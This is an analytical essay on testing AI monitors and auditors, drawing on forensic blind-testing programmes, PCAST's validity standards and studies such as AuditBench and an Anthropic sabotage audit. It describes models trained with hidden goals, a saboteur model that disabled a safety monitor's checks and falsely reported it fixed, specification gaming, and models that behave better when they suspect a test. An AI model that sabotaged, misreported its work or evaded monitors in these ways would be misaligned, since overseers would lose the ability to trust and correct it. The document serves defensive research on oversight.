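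Analysts sometimes recognized the disguised tests because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer or the bullets looked too clean. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". Anyone who spots a test gets a gift card, and anyone who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar. The reward gives analysts a reason to report their suspicions, so the laboratory can find out which results weren't blind.

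By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 samples. Analysts had completed 901 and recognized 51 as tests. The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, but that doesn't mean its analysts were always right. A result still counted as satisfactory if, for example, a fingerprint examiner searched the database and the right person wasn't among the candidates it returned. The total also includes 40 firearms cases in which a second examiner knowingly repeated a colleague's work without seeing the conclusion.

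Sometimes the answer key was wrong. In one case the division expected an analyst to find only cocaine, but the analyst found methamphetamine too. The analyst was right, because the division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

The tests also exposed mistakes unrelated to scientific judgment. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added another check. A black-box study would miss this kind of mistake because it gives examiners the items to compare and skips the paperwork. Similarly, a developer can add planted sessions to a monitor's ordinary queue to check whether the logs reach the monitor and its alarms reach a person.

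### What the firearms tests found

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 51 blind firearms cases that 11 examiners completed between 2015 and 2021. Two examiners had to agree on every conclusion, so the results reflect the laboratory's normal workflow, including verification.

| True answer | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
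| Same gun | 267 | 0 | 119 | 386 |
| Different guns | 0 | 37 | 106 | 143 |

Examiners made no false identifications and no false eliminations. This is encouraging, but a false positive rate of about 2% could still produce no errors in 143 non-matching comparisons. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the comparisons came from the same case.

The examiners also answered "inconclusive" on 74% of the non-matching comparisons. They eliminated only 13 of 72 non-matching pairs of bullets, always because of class characteristics rather than individual marks. The laboratory had deliberately made many of the cases difficult, so inconclusive results may be less common in its real casework.

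Supplies for blind testing cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for toxicology. That was only slightly more than the roughly $28,000 the laboratory spent on declared tests. The firearms samples cost nothing because staff made them in-house. Labour is the larger expense, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

The programme is still running, but it collects firearms results slowly. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) gives a 2025 goal of 156 blind cases in toxicology but only 12 in firearms. An AI developer can plant problems much faster, since software can generate the cases and run the monitor on them, though making the cases realistic may still take a lot of work.

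### Does it matter whether examiners know?

Blind testing is worth the trouble only if people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both declared and blind samples. False positives and false negatives were more common on the blind samples.

Newer evidence comes from the Houston programme, where examiners recognised some of the tests that were meant to be blind. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) compares those tests with the ones examiners didn't recognise. Its main finding, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), is that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realised they were being tested. If that is right, declared tests may make examiners look more cautious than they are in real cases.

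But this evidence is weak. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised any tests, and those tests may have been unusual in other ways, such as having odd-looking bullets. Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal's editor told Undark that the journal had begun investigating concerns about the paper.

An AI model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested, unlike a bullet, which carries the same marks whether or not it is part of a test. A developer may therefore need to keep the test secret from both the monitor and the model being monitored.

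### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular problem, and another team tries to find the problem without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how it was scored during training, and three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the goal.

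Anthropic later gave the same game to one of its auditing agents, the investigator, which found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Fixating on early hypotheses was one of its weaknesses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may overstate how well the agent would do on new problems, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing it.

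In 88% of runs, the test-building agent produced a test that could distinguish models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The agent that holds many probing conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. A developer would therefore also need to know how much of that reading is wasted.

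### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing an auditor on one hidden goal is not enough to show whether it is good in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model in four ways to have each of 14 hidden behaviours, producing 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviours, since a model that admitted to them when asked would be too easy to audit.

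The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes using an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another AI model judged any of the guesses right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
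| Answers from a version of the model adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools produced useful evidence but still made the agent worse. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own. On models that defer to users who are wrong, the reports raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64. But on models that withhold information to protect animals, a behavior agents nearly always found without help, successes fell from 60 to 37. These agents resemble the AI judges in Brown and colleagues' experiments that stopped investigating after a note said the work was complete.

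The agents also misunderstood good evidence. One group of models became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agents took it for flattery and missed the behaviour. In another case, a tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, which was a strong clue that the model was cheating on programming tests. The agents responded with general questions about coding and puzzles.

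A developer who copies an expert's workflow should test the whole workflow as well as each tool. A tool that helps an expert might distract the monitor, and the monitor might work best with a tool that no expert uses.

The success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a model that has no serious problem, and a real auditor will examine many such models. All 56 models in the test had a hidden behaviour, and the agent always had to guess what it was, so it could never answer that nothing was wrong. This is similar to the 2023 bullet test, where some examiners assumed that there had to be a match.

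### Are planted problems too easy to find?

One objection to all of these games is that a planted problem may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. As evidence, Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning (extra training on one specific thing) changes a small part of a model's internal activity in a way that researchers can read, and that simple techniques can sometimes reveal what the training was about. A problem that arises during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model and leave no such trace.

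Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same behaviours in several ways. Success rates averaged 51.3% across tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat alone, and none improved the success rate by more than about two percentage points. A developer who had tested the tools only on the easiest group would have concluded that several of them were useful.

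This doesn't fully answer the objection, because nobody knows which group, if any, resembles a model whose problem arose naturally. But even unrealistic tests can reveal a bad monitor. Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument. An instrument that fails the check shouldn't be trusted, although one that passes may still give wrong measurements in the field. A monitor that misses easy planted problems is unlikely to catch harder natural ones.

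Planted problems can also be too unlike real ones, which could make them easier or harder to find. Houston's laboratory made its tests more realistic by using drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. A developer can similarly start with real agent sessions and change as little as possible.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein and colleagues tried to make their test of Anthropic's audit realistic in this way. Using records of real work inside the company, they trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic by doing things like deleting data and breaking code. In one auditing scenario, one of these models had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It switched off the monitor's checks and reported that the monitor was fixed. The researchers did not train these three models to hide their sabotage. The test also included two benign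 models, which had no training in sabotage.

Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts by putting the models in different situations. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, giving each saboteur a ">97% chance" of trying to sabotage the company and each benign model less than a 50% chance.

Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs. So the result is fairly good evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage. It provides very little evidence about false positives, since only two models were benign and Bowman had some suspicions about both.

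The automated part of the audit did much worse alone. Its overall report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had almost always detected sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them into one report. Bowman recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Like the overlooked box in Houston, this was a failure to pass information along, and a developer who tested the monitor only on single transcripts would have missed it.

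The benign models made the comparison harder, because they misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. One gave a clearly false report in a scenario where it acted as a monitor. The researchers knew they hadn't trained this model to sabotage anything, but they couldn't be sure it had no problems. AuditBench has the same difficulty, since its models may have inherited flaws from the original Llama model. If an auditor reports a problem that nobody planted, it could be a false positive or a real discovery, so someone has to investigate before marking the answer wrong.

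### What if the model suspects a test?

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model might behave well during an audit because it recognises the audit. One saboteur's written reasoning included the question of whether a situation was real or a test. The audit still caught that saboteur, but the researchers had not tried to make any saboteur good at recognising tests, so their result doesn't show whether the audit would catch a model that recognises them well.

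This objection is more serious for audits than for monitors that read logs. An auditor has to get the model to misbehave, and a model that suspects it is being tested may not. A log records what the agent has already done, so a developer can test a monitor on it without worrying about what the agent suspects. The test measures how well the monitor recognises misbehaviour in the log, but not how often agents misbehave.

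The monitor might still recognise a test and judge more carefully than usual. A developer could borrow Houston's approach and ask the monitor, after it gives its verdict, whether the case looked like a test. If its error rate is lower on the cases it identifies as likely tests, its overall score probably overstates its usual accuracy. This check works only if the monitor reports its suspicions, and the comparison could mislead if the monitor is more likely to suspect unusually easy cases.

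### Testing monitors on matched pairs

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on 3,010 recorded responses from AI models. The responses come in pairs that answer the same request, and only one response in each pair contains misbehaviour. A monitor therefore can't score well by learning that certain kinds of request are suspicious, and the test measures both false negatives and false positives.

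The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour. The first is breaking an explicit safety rule, for example by writing insecure code. The second is sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the request leads the model to a wrong answer. The third is specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole to appear to have done a task it hasn't done.

Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors and found false negative rates from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). Monitors were best at catching broken safety rules. They often missed sycophancy, perhaps because its influence is spread through the whole response.

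Some monitors had to quote evidence whenever they reported misbehaviour, which is a natural rule to copy from a human workflow. The rule reduced the number of broken safety rules that monitors missed, but it sharply increased false alarms on those cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence makes a monitor more likely to overinterpret any text it could quote.

The researchers also trained a small Qwen model as a monitor to see whether learning from easily collected examples of misbehaviour would help it detect other kinds. Training on insecure code reduced its false negative rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. A monitor trained on sycophancy missed little misbehaviour of any kind, but it wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses.

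A monitor trained on all 153,581 examples still missed 70% of a set of specification gaming cases, up from 49% before any training. It had apparently learned the signs of misbehaviour in its training examples and treated their absence as evidence that nothing was wrong.

A monitor trained on known answers avoids the mistakes it would copy from experts, but it may not recognise a kind of problem that its training labels don't cover. In these results, a monitor tested only on insecure code would have looked almost perfect. A developer should therefore keep some kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data entirely and use them only for testing.

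Even then, half of the benchmark's responses are bad, which is very different from the proportion in a real queue. If 1% of sessions contained insecure code and a monitor caught all of it with a 3% false positive rate, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

### Why did the model do it?

Answers are hardest to find when everyone agrees on what a model did but not on why. An agent that deletes a file might be trying to hide something, or it might have misunderstood an instruction. Treutlein and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a model look for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage. It found such flaws even in the work of the benign models, because honest mistakes can look like sabotage.

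Investigating why a model acted as it did is sometimes called model forensics. An investigator first reads the record of what the model did and forms hypotheses about why. The investigator then changes the prompt or the environment in ways that should change the behaviour if one hypothesis is true but not if another is.

In an invented example, an agent deletes a log file after a failed test in 40 of 50 runs of the same task. It might be making room on a full disk, or it might be hiding the failure. The investigator first gives it plenty of disk space, and it still deletes the log in 38 of 50 runs. The investigator then restores the full disk but lets the test succeed, and the agent deletes the log in only 3 of 50. This is good evidence that the failure matters and disk space doesn't. But the agent might have learned to clear away the results of failed tests before trying again, so this doesn't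 prove that it wants to deceive anyone. Another experiment could check whether it is hiding the failure by telling it that someone has already seen it.

A model doesn't remember earlier runs, so the investigator can repeat the same situation as often as necessary, which isn't possible with a human suspect. Repetition matters because a model may act differently from one run to the next by chance.

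To measure whether such investigations get the right answer, researchers need cases where they already know the motive. They could get this knowledge from several sources, but all have weaknesses.

Researchers can plant a motive in a model, as they do in auditing games, but the model may not learn exactly the motive they intended. Treutlein and colleagues trained models to sabotage only Anthropic's work, but the models also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. An investigator who concluded that these models had learned a motive to sabotage coding work in general would be marked wrong, even though that conclusion might describe the models more accurately than the intended motive does.

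Researchers can also use the model's own account. Some of the saboteurs' reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, which is strong evidence when the model's actions fit that goal. But models can also make false confessions, as in AuditBench, where models that researchers had adjusted to be more honest often admitted to bad behaviours they didn't have, which sent the auditing agent after false leads.

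Yang and colleagues labeled sycophancy by experiment, keeping a case only if a model answered a question correctly without a misleading hint and then gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. This rules out most cases in which the model lacked the knowledge to answer. A single change of answer could still be due to chance, so several runs with and without the hint would make the label more reliable. The method can show that the hint caused the error, but not whether the model was trying to please the user or had come to believe the hint.

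For specification gaming, Yang and colleagues had two experts review each response and kept it only if both agreed that the model was strategically exploiting a loophole. This probably removed many doubtful cases, but it also made the remaining ones easier than those a monitor would have to judge in practice. And if both experts tend to mistake incompetence for strategy, a monitor with the same tendency will score well. So on questions of motive, a test with supposedly known answers can end up measuring agreement with experts.

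A developer can reduce this problem by having the monitor report what the agent did separately from why it did it. Planted cases can provide reliable answers about what the agent did. For why it did it, the monitor could list the plausible explanations and suggest an experiment to distinguish between them. The developer could then run the experiment and see which explanation correctly predicted the result.

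## What did forensic reformers require of an expert method, and what would that require of a monitor?

A developer with a good set of known-answer cases still has to decide how much testing is enough before relying on a monitor. Scientists, prosecutors and judges in the United States have argued about the same question in forensic science since the 1990s, when DNA tests began to show that expert witnesses had helped convict innocent people.

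### What DNA tests exposed

Early DNA laboratories had no consistent rule for deciding whether two profiles matched, and in a 1989 case a New York court refused to admit the evidence. Scientists then developed reliable procedures, and lawyers began using DNA to re-examine old convictions. By 2016, DNA testing had cleared 342 people. In roughly half of their cases, an expert had either relied on a method that nobody had seriously tested or made invalid claims about a method's accuracy.

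These figures come from a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST, which advised President Obama. The report also describes a 2002 check on the FBI's hair examiners. DNA tests showed that in 11% of the matches they had made under a microscope, the hairs came from different people. This is not a false positive rate, which would be the share of hair pairs from different people that the examiners called a match.

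Congress had authorised a broader review in 2005, which produced the National Academy of Sciences' 2009 report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The committee found that courts admitted much forensic evidence, including firearms comparisons, "without any meaningful scientific validation". It blamed the whole system, including uneven training and a shortage of good research, rather than a few bad analysts. As *Science, evidence, law, and justice* recounts, the report led to a short-lived national commission and longer-lasting standards committees. In 2015 Obama asked PCAST what else forensic science needed.

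### Two kinds of validity

PCAST wanted two kinds of evidence about any method that compares features, such as the ridges of two fingerprints.

*Foundational validity* means that studies have shown the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured rates that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if an examiner who repeats it tends to reach the same result, and reproducible if different examiners tend to agree. *Validity as applied* means that a competent examiner carried out the method properly in a particular case. To show this, examiners need their own test results and must let other scientists see their notes. They should also report the method's error rates and show that the studies used samples like those in the case.

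The route to foundational validity depends on the method. An objective method specifies each step in so much detail that the person or machine carrying it out needs little or no judgment, so researchers can test the steps one by one. A subjective method relies on the examiner to decide which features matter and how much similarity is enough. Nobody can inspect those decisions directly, so PCAST required black-box studies, with these conditions:

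- Enough examiners take part, and the samples resemble real evidence.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the answers.
- Researchers fix the design and analysis in advance.
- The people who run the study have no stake in the result.
- Other scientists can check the data and software.
- Separate groups run several studies and reach similar conclusions.

PCAST said that a method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and might need to be much lower depending on its use. Fingerprint comparison passed. The FBI's own studies suggested an error rate of around one in several hundred, far higher than the profession had claimed but well under 5%. Simple DNA analysis also passed. Firearms comparison did not pass, because PCAST found only one well-designed study and wanted others to reproduce it. PCAST found no studies that supported bitemark comparison, hair comparison,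 or matching a shoeprint to a particular shoe.

### Why experience didn't count

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases. The figure came from dividing the one mistake the FBI knew of by the 11 million identifications its examiners had made over 11 years. PCAST pointed out that this calculation assumes every mistake came to light.

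*Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives a starker example, in which a forensic witness claims an error rate of zero. When the court asks how that is possible, the witness replies that "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". A jury that trusts an expert will convict whether or not the expert is right, so convictions are poor evidence of accuracy.

Experience can't replace testing because examiners rarely find out the right answer in casework, so they can't count their mistakes or learn much from them. PCAST accepted that experience might qualify a surgeon to judge whether another doctor had acted appropriately. But how often two different guns leave similar marks is a question of fact, which an examiner can't answer by being confident.

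AI developers can make the FBI's mistake by counting only known incidents. Sophos's automated triage system had two known outright misses in six months, but nobody investigated most of the alerts it closed, so that count doesn't give its false negative rate.

### The replies

The US Justice Department objected on the day the report came out, saying that PCAST had left out "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST asked the department and others to identify the studies, and received 26 responses that cited more than 400 papers. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that it had already reviewed the vast majority of these papers. The department told PCAST in late December that it had no additional studies to offer.

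In other replies to the report, the FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science has to meet high standards. But the National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents prosecutors, wrote to the president to object to the report's logic.

Many forensic organisations argued that they could establish validity without black-box tests. They cited examiners' training and experience, and research on how much fingerprints and hairs vary between people. A committee whose work included hair comparison acknowledged that the discipline's error rate was unknown, but denied that this made it "any less scientific". PCAST replied that the error rate was the central issue. It was right on this point, because research on how much hair varies doesn't show how often an examiner confuses similar hairs from two people.

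Fingerprint specialists compared their field to medicine, where doctors often act on experience when they have no good studies. PCAST answered that doctors treat patients who have consented and who stand to benefit, while the rules of evidence require expert witnesses to use reliable methods. The specialists also worried that black-box studies would take scarce money away from research into objective methods. PCAST partly agreed, saying that once black-box studies have measured a subjective method's accuracy, further studies of that kind are probably less useful than work on an objective replacement.

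### What courts did

PCAST left decisions about admitting evidence to judges. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert*, a judge may consider whether anyone has tested a method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. The error rate is only one factor, so a judge can admit a method whose error rate is unknown.

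Judges quickly began citing the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study. The National Institute of Justice describes a case about the bombing of a federal courthouse in San Diego, in which the judge cited the study's 0.1% false positive rate and admitted the fingerprint evidence. In *United States v. McCluskey* (2013), the defence quoted the National Academy's complaint that nobody had run a controlled study of fingerprint accuracy. The complaint was out of date by then, and the court cited the FBI study in reply. The court in *United States v. Fell* (2016) cited the same error rates.

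Some judges were more demanding. In 2004 an appeals court recommended that prosecutors try to show the individual examiner's error rate, which is close to what PCAST later required for validity as applied. Judge Catharine Easterly wrote in 2016 that an examiner's certainty about toolmarks was worth no more than "the vision of a psychic". The *Shipp* ruling of 2019 limited what a firearms examiner could say. But Faigman and colleagues, in a legal treatise quoted by the blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), complained that courts had "largely ignored" a near-consensus among scientists that much of the forensic expertise courts admit is unsound.

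Much of the argument has since moved from whether to test examiners to how to interpret the tests. There is now more than one large study of firearms examiners, which answers PCAST's original objection. Critics reply that the error rates are still unknown because of how the studies treat inconclusive results, volunteers and missing answers. Even the fingerprint error rates are averages, but a court assessing a badly smudged print needs to know how often examiners are wrong about prints like it.

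### Proposed Rule 707

Federal courts have a similar problem with evidence produced by AI. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including any AI tools they rely on. But no rule directly prevents a witness who isn't an expert from reporting what an AI system concluded. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) relays law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

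To fill the gap, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence proposed Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would have required machine-generated evidence to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. Commenters disagreed about whether courts needed it. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Another common criticism was that it would encourage people to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's response that "the status quo already allows this".

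Proposed Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to move ahead with it. The committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated", and planned to have technology experts examine the new draft in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

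The draft rule would rarely matter to a company that monitors its own agents, unless someone offered the monitor's output in a federal court. It is still useful as a list of what lawyers would ask about an AI system's reliability: whether its training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, whether other people can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

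According to the drafters, a court should usually reject the output of a system that nobody can explain, but an expert could overcome the problem by showing how developers trained the system and that validation studies found a low error rate. PCAST took a similar view of human examiners, whose reasoning nobody can inspect either.

### Applying the standard to a monitor

When a language model reads a log, nobody has specified which features should count or how much weight each should get, so its judgment is subjective even though it runs automatically. By PCAST's reasoning, that judgment needs black-box testing, however clear the model's written explanations are. The ordinary software around the model, which collects logs, removes triage notes and delivers alarms, is objective, and a developer can test it step by step.

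Testing a monitor is simpler than testing a profession in one respect. PCAST wanted many examiners in each study because examiners differ. A developer can run the same model with the same instructions everywhere, so that one thorough test covers every copy.

Validity as applied still needs a separate check. A well-tested monitor can fail in a particular session because half the log is missing or because someone has changed its instructions since the test. The developer should record the monitor's version, full input and searches so that another investigator can find out what happened. The developer also has a stake in the result, so under PCAST's conditions someone else should test the monitor.

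How strict the standard should be depends on how people use the monitor's output. PCAST applied its requirements to evidence in criminal trials and accepted that police may follow less certain leads during an investigation. An alarm that only prompts a person to read a log is like a lead, because that person can discover that the alarm was false. The comparison doesn't hold for sessions the monitor clears, because usually nobody reads them. A company that cites a lack of alarms as evidence that its agents are safe needs a well-measured false negative rate.

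PCAST's standard, together with the experiments on experts and AI judges, suggests seven tests for an imitation-based monitor:

| Test | What to report |
|---|---|
| The monitor's own accuracy | False positive and false negative rates on known-answer cases like those it will meet, with the uncertainty |
| The experts' accuracy | The same rates for the people it copies |
| The monitor's departures from the experts | How often they disagree, separately for bad and harmless cases, and who was right |
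| Inconclusive results and escalations | How many there were, and what happened to them |
| Irrelevant context | How many verdicts change when only the context changes |
| Case types | Separate error rates for each kind of misbehaviour and each kind of task |
| Retesting | New results whenever the monitor or the monitored model changes |

### How many bad cases are enough?

A monitor that catches every bad case in a test may still miss some in use. PCAST gives the example of a study that found no errors in 100 independent tests. Telling a jury that the error rate was zero would be misleading, because a true rate of up to 3% could reasonably have produced the same result.

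The calculation is short. If a monitor misses a share *p* of bad cases, its chance of catching all *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Independent bad cases, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
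| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a monitor misses fewer than about 1% of bad cases, a developer needs to test it on 300 bad cases without a miss. With one miss, the same claim requires about 470 cases, and with two misses about 630. The developer also has to choose the number of cases in advance, because these figures don't hold if someone keeps adding cases until the result looks good.

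The first row of the table applies to Anthropic's test with three saboteurs. The audit caught all three, but that result alone rules out only miss rates above 63%. Even that limit assumes the three were independent, although the same researchers trained them from versions of the same model.

Running one scenario 300 times doesn't provide 300 independent cases. If the monitor recognises a deleted log file in the first run, it will probably recognise it in the other 299, because the clue is the same each time. The runs show that the monitor rarely misses that scenario, but they provide almost no evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. For scenarios in general, *n* is 1 and the upper limit on the miss rate is 95%. Eilertsen and colleagues' test has this problem, because they ran their security agent 100 times on one attack.

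Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times without a miss. If the scenario determines whether the monitor succeeds, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5%. If chance alone determines the result of each run, the test contains 300 independent cases, and the limit is 1%. Many tests fall between these extremes. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 300 runs are equivalent to roughly 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent cases, and the limit is about 5%.

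Repeated runs are useful for checking whether the monitor gives the same answer each time, but a developer who can afford 300 runs will usually learn more about the miss rate from 300 different scenarios. Those scenarios should come from different sources, because a model that writes all of them from one template may repeat the same clue in different words.

Even 300 well-made cases support the 1% limit only for the kinds of cases in the test, so the limit doesn't cover misbehaviour that nobody thought to include.

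### When almost nothing is wrong

When bad actions are rare, a monitor with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one agent action in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor has the error rates from the 2011 fingerprint study, 0.1% for false positives and 7.5% for false negatives. Out of a million actions, 100 are bad, and the monitor catches about 92 of them. It also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

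Catching more of the bad actions would barely help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 would be right in only 9% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. To show that the rate was that low, a developer would need to run the monitor on about 32,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms.

A second monitor can help if its errors differ from the first one's. The developer could act only when both raise an alarm. If the two had the same error rates but made their errors independently, both would flag about 86 bad actions and one harmless one. About 99% of these combined alarms would be correct, but the pair would miss 14 bad actions, compared with about eight for one monitor alone. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 false alarms would remain, and only about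 15% of the combined alarms would be correct. A developer therefore has to test the pair together instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

### Counting what the monitor passes on

PCAST recommended leaving inconclusive results out of the false positive rate that a jury hears. It imagined a method that gave 990 inconclusive results and ten false positives in 1,000 tests. A 1% false positive rate would be misleading, since every firm conclusion was wrong. Leaving out inconclusive results makes sense in a trial because prosecutors mostly rely on firm conclusions.

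A monitor's developer needs to track what happens to its inconclusive results, because they affect how many bad sessions the whole system misses. Suppose that out of 300 bad sessions, a monitor flags 240, clears 15 and sends 45 to human reviewers as inconclusive. Counting only its conclusive results, it misses 15 of 255, or 5.9%. If the reviewers catch 80% of the sessions they receive, they miss nine more, and the whole system misses 24 of 300, or 8%. If the reviewers are too busy to read any of the 45, the system misses 60 of 300, or 20%.

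The number of harmless sessions a monitor escalates also matters. If it escalates 5% of a million harmless sessions, reviewers have 50,000 to read, so a test that gives them plenty of time may not show how they would perform with that workload.

### Context, case types and retesting

To test for contextual bias, a developer can give the monitor each log with and without a triage note, an earlier verdict or the agent's name. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the developer should also run each log twice without the extra information. Suppose 6 of 300 correct verdicts change between the two plain runs, and 45 change when the developer adds a false note. The note accounts for roughly 39 changes, or 13% of the verdicts. The developer should test true notes too, because a monitor that ignores all notes may miss useful corrections.

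Separate results for each type of case matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a monitor misses 3% of one kind of bad case and 48% of another, and the first kind makes up 90% of bad cases and the second 10%, its overall miss rate is 7.5%. An agent that favoured the second kind, deliberately or not, would escape detection about half the time. PCAST similarly noted that a method for analysing DNA mixtures that works when a suspect contributed a large share of the DNA may not work when the share is 1%.

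Reporting by type requires more test cases. If a developer divides 300 bad cases equally among ten types and the monitor catches them all, the upper limit on the miss rate for each type is 9.5%. Supporting a 1% limit for every type would take 3,000 cases. A developer who can't test that many could concentrate on the types that would do the most damage and report the higher limits for the rest.

FBI rules require DNA analysts to take proficiency tests twice a year. A fixed schedule suits a monitor less well, because a software update can change all of its verdicts at once. After changing the monitor, the developer can test the new version on the old logs, provided nobody has used those logs to improve it. Testing is harder after a change to the monitored model, because the old logs record the old model's behavior and the developer needs new ones.

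### What a developer could skip

A developer can rely on a monitor whose accuracy has been well measured on the kinds of cases it will handle, even without knowing how accurate the experts are or how often the monitor disagrees with them. Testing the monitor directly measures its error rate, while adding the experts' error rate to the rate of disagreement gives only an upper bound, often a loose one.

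The direct test is usually easier as well. To measure the experts' accuracy, a developer needs cases with known answers, and running the monitor on those cases takes little extra work. The indirect route is useful mainly when someone else has tested the experts and won't release the cases, or when the answers may have been in the monitor's training data. Even then, the developer has to measure how often the monitor disagrees with the experts on cases similar to those used to test them. Otherwise, adding that rate to the experts' error rate doesn't give a valid bound on the monitor's error rate.

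Some developers will still need to test the experts. If the monitor escalates cases to human reviewers, the system's accuracy depends partly on theirs, as in the example with 45 escalated sessions. A developer who wants to replace the reviewers needs to know whether the monitor is better than they are. Where the right answer depends on how people interpret a policy, the experts' judgments may be the only standard available.

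A developer should skip the context test only for information that ordinary software removes before the monitor sees it. If the test cases include triage notes that are as accurate as the real ones, the monitor's measured accuracy already reflects the notes' influence. But the notes could become less accurate later, and an agent could put misleading claims in its own log.

The other tests are part of measuring accuracy well. A single error rate doesn't show how often the current monitor will be wrong if the rate ignores escalations, averages over very different cases, or comes from an earlier version of the monitor.

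## What are the alternatives to copying experts, and when is copying better?

A developer who has cases with known answers can use them to compare several monitors, including some that don't copy anyone. If the cases are good enough, that comparison should settle the choice. Often the developer has too few cases, or real problems may look different from them. Then it matters how each kind of monitor tends to go wrong.

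### The case for copying

When a monitor works like an expert, reviewers can check its individual steps. If it looked up an address, searched the logs and traced a machine to its owner, an analyst who disagrees can repeat the step that looks wrong. A bare risk score includes no steps to check. But people can follow every step and still miss the mistake. Recchia and colleagues found that the freelancers they studied grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after checking them. They also warn that even highly trained judges may assume that a generally competent model can be trusted on a particular task.

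Experts also know things that nobody has written down. For example, the university analysts know about students' network tunnels, and a model trained on enough of their verdicts could learn this without a manual. But it would also learn the analysts' unexamined habits, and the developer would have no list of either the knowledge or the habits. A monitor that had learned to close tunnel alerts would probably also close one that an intruder caused.

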